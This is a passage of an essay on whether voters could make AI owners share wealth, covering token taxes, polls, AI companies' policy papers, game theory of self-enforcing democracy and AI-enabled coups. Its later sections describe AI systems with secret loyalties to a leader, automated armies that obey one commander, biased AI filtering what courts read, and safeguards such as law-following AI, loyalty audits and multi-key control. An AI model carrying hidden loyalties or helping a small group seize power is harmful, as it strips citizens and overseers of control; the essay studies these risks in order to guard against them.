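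Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to verify token counts from outside, and that companies can avoid the tax by running open models on their own hardware. They also acknowledge that the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services, but they hope that a group of countries acting together could withstand this.

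To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumers and exempt businesses. But in an economy where AI does nearly all the work, businesses would probably use most tokens, so a broad consumption tax on everything they sell would raise much more.

Voters' chances of making AI owners pay therefore differ greatly by country. Americans could tax shareholders who live in the United States and companies that want access to its market. Voters in a country with no large AI companies could outvote their own rich, but most of the AI owners would live abroad. They could still collect some revenue from the AI they use through a token tax or a consumption tax.

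### What voters have asked for so far

Polls do not show the large majority for redistribution that the model predicts. In 2020, the Pew Research Center asked 11,001 American adults about a federal payment of around $1,000 a month to every adult citizen, whether or not they work, and found 45% in favour and 54% opposed. In 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University asked 3,297 American adults about a basic income for people who lose their jobs because of AI, and 48% supported it. Most supporters wanted companies to pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. Both polls predate ChatGPT, and most respondents had a job or could expect to find one, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would vote if they had no job and no prospect of one.

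The Stanford political economist Andy Hall expects opinion to change only when people lose work. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in May 2026, Hall notes that AI was not among Americans' twenty most important issues. When an April Fox News poll let people name any issue, at most 1% named AI. State bills about AI and work were mostly modest, such as limits on monitoring workers or on automated hiring and firing.

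Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI, but calls the threshold arbitrary. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise would have been enough to reverse the result of the 2024 presidential election. But those estimates come mostly from ordinary recessions, in which output and employment fall together. In an AI boom, output would rise while employment fell.

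The backlash could spread beyond people who lose their jobs. Hall cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who found that voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. Someone with a secure job may vote differently after a neighbour is laid off or a daughter can't find a first job. This would help build a majority before most people had lost their wages.

But unemployment may be a poor measure of lost leverage. Economists in a survey that Hall describes forecast only 6% unemployment in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly, but they expected the share of people in the labour force to fall more substantially over time. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so millions could lose their wages while the unemployment rate stayed below Hall's threshold.

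Data centres have already become a political target. Hall reports that calls for moratoria on building them are getting louder, and that Graham Platner, a populist Senate candidate in Maine, said he would support "anything" that slowed construction. But Hall also cites the writer Matthew Yglesias's argument that this opposition is more about unwanted local building than about AI. The opposition is also little evidence that voters could win redistribution, because a town that turns away a data centre gets no share of its profits, and the company can build somewhere else.

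### What AI companies have offered

Some of the companies that would pay these taxes have proposed versions of them. In April 2026, OpenAI released a 13-page paper of ideas that it called "early and exploratory" in its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). They include a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, reports that the paper also discusses higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and a tax on automated labour. OpenAI invited comments, received more than 400 responses and offered research grants of up to $100,000.

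Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sets out nine groups of ideas, most of them from outside economists, arranged by how badly AI disrupts work. If the disruption is mild, governments would subsidise training and speed up permits for data centres and power lines. If it is moderate, they might tax computing power or tokens, which Anthropic says deserves serious study even though it would reduce its own profits. For the fastest scenarios, the ideas include sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes and a low-rate tax on business wealth. Anthropic says the ideas in the paper are not necessarily its own positions.

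Anthropic's later framework (2026) goes further by recommending an investment account for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies and started before any disruption is visible so that the money has time to grow. At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would expand unemployment insurance and support rules that make companies replace workers more slowly. For unprecedented unemployment, *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, wealth funds and shared equity. Anthropic is less certain about the right answers at that stage, so its plan is least detailed for the scenario in which voters have lost all their leverage.

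Hall thinks offers like these cannot settle the matter, because lasting social contracts come from conflict between groups with real power. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes, the populist senator Huey Long and the Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions. Hall sees an offer made by the companies causing the disruption, before the public has organised, as one side's opening bid. Hall expects voters who have lost their jobs to demand bans on AI in some industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and taxes perhaps ten times as heavy as anything the companies have suggested.

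Within weeks of the companies' offers, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded more, without waiting for unemployment to rise. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he had proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the companies would pay in shares to a public fund. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published by Sanders' office, cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's own wealth fund proposals in support, so the companies' offers have already become a starting point for larger demands.

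A one-time levy on existing wealth has an economic advantage, because owners cannot avoid it if they didn't see it coming. But Korinek and Lockwood consider such levies impractical, since investors would fear a second one and might invest elsewhere next time. They prefer public funds that use tax revenue to buy stakes in AI companies. The stakes would pay little if AI stalled and a lot if it replaced most work, which is when taxes on wages would fail.

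Hall proposes that companies commit now to sharing profits and compensating workers if unemployment reaches a set level. People could then bargain over the terms while their jobs still give them leverage. Strikes were part of the pressure behind the New Deal, and people without work could not strike. The Townsend movement is a more hopeful precedent, because many of its supporters were too old to work and had little leverage over Roosevelt except their votes. They never got the $200 a month they asked for, but Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935.

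## Who would enforce an election result or a court ruling

If a majority voted to tax AI owners, the losing side would still have to leave office and the owners would still have to pay. Election officials can declare a winner and judges can rule on a case, but they have no soldiers, while a defeated president commands the army until the handover. In a self-enforcing democracy, losers and rulers still obey the rules because each does better by obeying than by defying them.

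In Adam Przeworski's classic account, *Democracy and the Market* (1991), a party that loses an election accepts the result because it can expect to win another one, while a fight would be damaging and might fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competing in later elections is worth 20 to the losing party, permanent power is worth 100, and the harm it would suffer in a fight is 30. With a 40% chance of winning the fight, the party can expect only 10 from it, so it leaves office. If automated forces raise that chance to 80%, it can expect 50, so it stays. Grossman (2002) similarly finds in *Constitution or Conflict?* that a constitution can settle a dispute if neither side has a big advantage in civil conflict.

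Writing these bargains down does not make anyone obey them, and most have not lasted. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. At a constant rate of failure, about one in nine would survive for fifty years. But rich democracies have done much better, and a country can replace its constitution and stay democratic.

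### A game with two groups of citizens

Przeworski's account leaves open who would resist a ruler who refused to leave office. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In this model, a ruler can rob one group if the others stand aside, but loses power if all the groups resist together. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) starts from the simplest case, a sovereign and two citizens.

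Suppose the two groups, A and B, each have 10, again with invented numbers. The ruler can take 4 from A. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both groups take part. If both resist, the ruler falls and each group ends up with 9. If A resists alone, it ends up with 5, compared with 6 if it gives in. B keeps all 10 if it stands aside, so if this happens only once, B stands aside, A gives in, and the ruler takes the 4.

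B has a reason to help A if B might be the next victim. Suppose A will help B later only if B helps now. Standing aside saves B 1 today but exposes it to a loss of 4 later, so B should help if it thinks the chance of being robbed is more than one in four. The ruler can make B less likely to help by offering it a share of what is taken from A. If B's share is 2 of the 4 taken, B gives up 3 by helping, the original 1 plus the share, so it should help only if it thinks the chance of being robbed is more than three in four.

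Even groups that want to help each other can fail, because a group that acts alone loses and each needs to know that the other will act. That is hard to know when people disagree about which taxes, arrests or emergency decrees go too far. A constitution sets those limits in advance, and a court can announce that the ruler has exceeded them. Weingast applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Many Tories had stood by while the Crown attacked their rivals, the Whigs. James II then turned on the Tories too, the two parties united against him, and the Declaration of Rights set out what later kings could not do.

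Elections can help citizens coordinate protests against a ruler. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2011) argues that citizens who can threaten to revolt still need elections because each sees different evidence of how well the government is doing, so nobody knows whether enough others are ready to protest. If the ruler cancels a scheduled election or blatantly rigs it, everyone notices and knows that the others have noticed.

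The game also depends on people defending rights that benefit somebody else. Mittal and Weingast (2013) conclude in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. Slave owners needed enslaved people's work more than almost any employer needs its staff, but this gave enslaved people no rights, because owners could use violence to stop them from refusing to work. To have leverage, people must therefore be able to refuse as well as be needed.

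### What citizens could still withhold

Weingast's game requires resistance to leave the ruler worse off, but it doesn't require citizens to have jobs. Strikes and tax refusal can hurt a ruler, and so can refusal by human enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police and officials who carry out orders and rulings.

South Korea came close to testing this in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed, though Yoon denied giving the order. Yoon complied when the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

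Suppose that staying in office is worth 20 to a ruler who would gain 4 by breaking the rules. The ruler obeys if breaking them brings more than a 20% chance of losing office. Suppose also that strikes would have a 30% chance of bringing the ruler down, and that refusals by enforcers would have an independent 30% chance. Together, they give a 51% chance that the ruler loses office. If AI replaces only the workers or only the enforcers, the chance falls to 30%, and the ruler still obeys. If AI replaces both, the chance falls to zero, and the ruler breaks the rules.

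In practice, the two kinds of resistance affect each other. If AI replaces only workers, soldiers will still have friends and relatives among the people they might have to shoot. But they will also be among the few people with paid jobs, and a government with AI revenue could pay them very well to stay loyal. If AI replaces only enforcers, machines could clear a picket line but could not do the strikers' work, so a crackdown would leave the ruler with a damaged economy. However, slavery shows that enough force can sometimes make people work.

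Citizens would be in a much worse position if AI replaced both workers and soldiers. In Weingast's game, one group of citizens helps another because it may need help in return later. People who could neither stop the economy nor affect a fight would have no help to offer, so they would drop out of the game. AI owners, generals and senior politicians might then keep a stable bargain among themselves that excluded everyone else.

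Courts could face the same difficulty in ordinary disputes. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that law can work without a central authority to impose penalties. An institution declares what counts as wrong, and ordinary people punish wrongdoers by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputation. A company that needs staff and customers has to take that threat seriously, but one that has no staff and trades mainly with other automated companies would have to worry only about how those companies respond.

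Software has advanced faster than robotics, so AI will probably replace most office workers before most soldiers. Human enforcers could then protect citizens for some years after strikes stopped working. But many enforcers work in offices. Tax inspectors, benefits officers and court clerks could be among the first replaced, and a government would have a financial reason to replace them even if it had no plan to break the law.

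### Rulers who need fewer accomplices

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to a particular leader, hidden loyalties known to only a few people, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that anyone who wants to stage a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and most people won't cooperate with something they find abhorrent. She added that a small group with a large AI workforce would not need their cooperation.

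The argument that automation would reduce the number of accomplices a coup needs is convincing. It is less clear when the reduction would be large enough to matter, because a coup would still need some accomplices and nobody has yet tried one with an automated army.

Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to take the vote away. In the scenario Hadshar described to Qureshi, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies, so the candidates approve of what those companies do. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the most generous state payments wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. In this scenario the public signal in Fearon's model never comes, because elections happen on time and votes are counted honestly. But voters would still get an income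 from their votes, which is considerably more than Drago and Laine expect them to keep.

AI could also weaken the coordination that Weingast's game depends on. Hadshar thinks events will move so fast that journalists and Supreme Court justices will need AI to filter what they read. If the filters are biased, a court might never learn that the government has exceeded its powers, or half the country might not believe the court.

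The best evidence on AI and protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and co-authors compared local police purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Police bought more of it after unrest, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. The researchers instead looked at the effect of weather, because people protest more when conditions are good. Weather had less effect on unrest in places that had already bought the technology. In later work, the researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of unrest at home.

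That is fairly good evidence that surveillance makes it harder for citizens to act together. But human police were using the cameras, in a country where voters could not remove the government. The evidence doesn't show that a democratic government with the same cameras would stop obeying the courts.

Autocrats also have to keep their own supporters loyal. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, argues that some became more repressive after opening their economies because they needed to reassure party officials and officers who felt threatened by the reforms. Kaire suggests that AI could change this in China. If a new AI elite owes its success to Xi Jinping, he could rely on its support and act more freely against established insiders. He would then have less reason to repress people to please the old elite, but the old elite would also find it harder to stop him. Kaire says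 it is too early to know how far this will go.

### Owners need the law too

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the pessimistic case. It describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people own all the automation, trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would be pointless because nobody would want the labour, and so would revolts, since a robot army would shoot without hesitation. A basic income paid for by the owners would depend on their benevolence.

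A commenter replied that taxes do not depend on benevolence, because states collect them under threat of force. Owners also depend on the state, since they hold mostly legal title and an expectation that law enforcement will side with them in a dispute. If formal power collapsed whenever it did not match physical power, workers would have taken over the factories long ago.

The commenter thinks AI could even strengthen formal power, because officials use discretion while a well-designed machine does what its designer intended. A government formally controls the army and can tax, so it should gain at least as much from this as the owners do. The commenter also doubts that American democracy survives mainly because labour's share of income is 60% instead of zero. A democracy in which labour was worthless would still have fewer plausible challengers than a monarchy, and a better way to decide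 who rules next.

Weingast's theory partly supports this, since a ruler may fear soldiers more than striking workers. But the commenter accepts that the possibility of revolts and coups is an important check today, and that formal checks would have to become stronger to replace it.

The essay's author answered that today's institutions depend on mutual need. Without that need, they might last for a while out of inertia, until people in power gradually noticed what they could get away with. The author argued that workers never took the factories because most of them had tolerable lives, and a revolution would have meant risking death alongside millions of others for something that might turn out worse. Owners with loyal robots would face almost none of those risks.

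This is a good reply to the comparison with workers, but it assumes that the owners have the robots. If the state has them, owners need courts as much as anyone and have a reason to resist a government that ignores rulings. Unfortunately for voters, owners need courts to protect property, which British courts did well long before most British men could vote.

Another commenter raised the problem of an automated army under one commander. Plotters now have to recruit many people in secret, any of whom might go to the authorities, but "An AI army doesn't snitch". The first commenter thought the government would notice if a billionaire started building automated tanks. The second was more worried about generals or a head of state taking over an army that an earlier government had automated with little thought for safeguards. This commenter thought it unlikely in any particular country, but a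 real concern for one or two countries over the following fifteen years or so.

That scenario is the most serious problem for the view that AI strengthens formal power. Machines that reliably follow the chain of command protect citizens from rebels, mutinous officers and private armies, but not from the person at the top.

### Machines that can refuse

AI makes it easier to build an army that reports to one person, but it also makes it easier to build one that follows the law. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have proposed "law-following AI", meaning AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders, including orders from the government that uses them.

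In September 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock school, although a federal court had ordered the school to integrate. President Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent in paratroopers, and the students went to school. The guardsmen followed orders both times. Law-following machines in their place would have refused the governor's order, so enforcement of the ruling would not have depended on the president's choice.

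Machines would refuse a governor's order that a federal judge considered illegal only if their designers had told them to accept the judge's reading of the law over the governor's. A president who claims emergency powers will usually have a lawyer who says the order is legal, so the machines would need a rule about whom to believe and what to do while a case is pending. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law. Machines would then enforce an unjust law more reliably than human police, some of whom would choose not to enforce it.

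Somebody would also have to check that the machines would follow the law. The first commenter notes that militaries find AI much harder to verify than physical weapons. Auditors could look for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But Hadshar told Qureshi that such audits would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly keeping a way to switch off its systems if the government used them to seize power. Government oversight of AI companies guards against the companies but makes it easier for officials to abuse their position.

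Hadshar therefore favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A court or legislature with its own AI could examine what the executive's AI was doing as fast as that AI worked. But dividing power may not be enough. In *rosehadshar's Shortform*, Hadshar prefers the view that checks and balances exist to preserve something like kindness in the whole system. A president, a legislature and a few AI companies could check one another effectively and still agree to neglect everyone else.

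Control of automated forces could be divided more directly. Nine officials from different institutions could each hold a key, and the forces would accept an order only if enough of them signed it. If five signatures were required, a plot would need five keyholders, and blocking a legitimate order would also take five. Raising the requirement to seven would make a plot harder, but any three keyholders could then block an order to defend the country. Citizens worried about a coup would therefore want a higher number than governments worried about a sudden attack. One way around this is to require fewer signatures for defending the border than for using force at home.

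*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests going further and giving every citizen a piece of the key that authorises orders to AI. Thousands or millions of people acting together could then withhold their consent, even if nobody needed their work. This would put citizens back into Weingast's game, because other groups would have a reason to want their help. The essay leaves open how to build such a system so that no single person could freeze the country, and says it would probably work only within one country. It would also have to be in place from the beginning.
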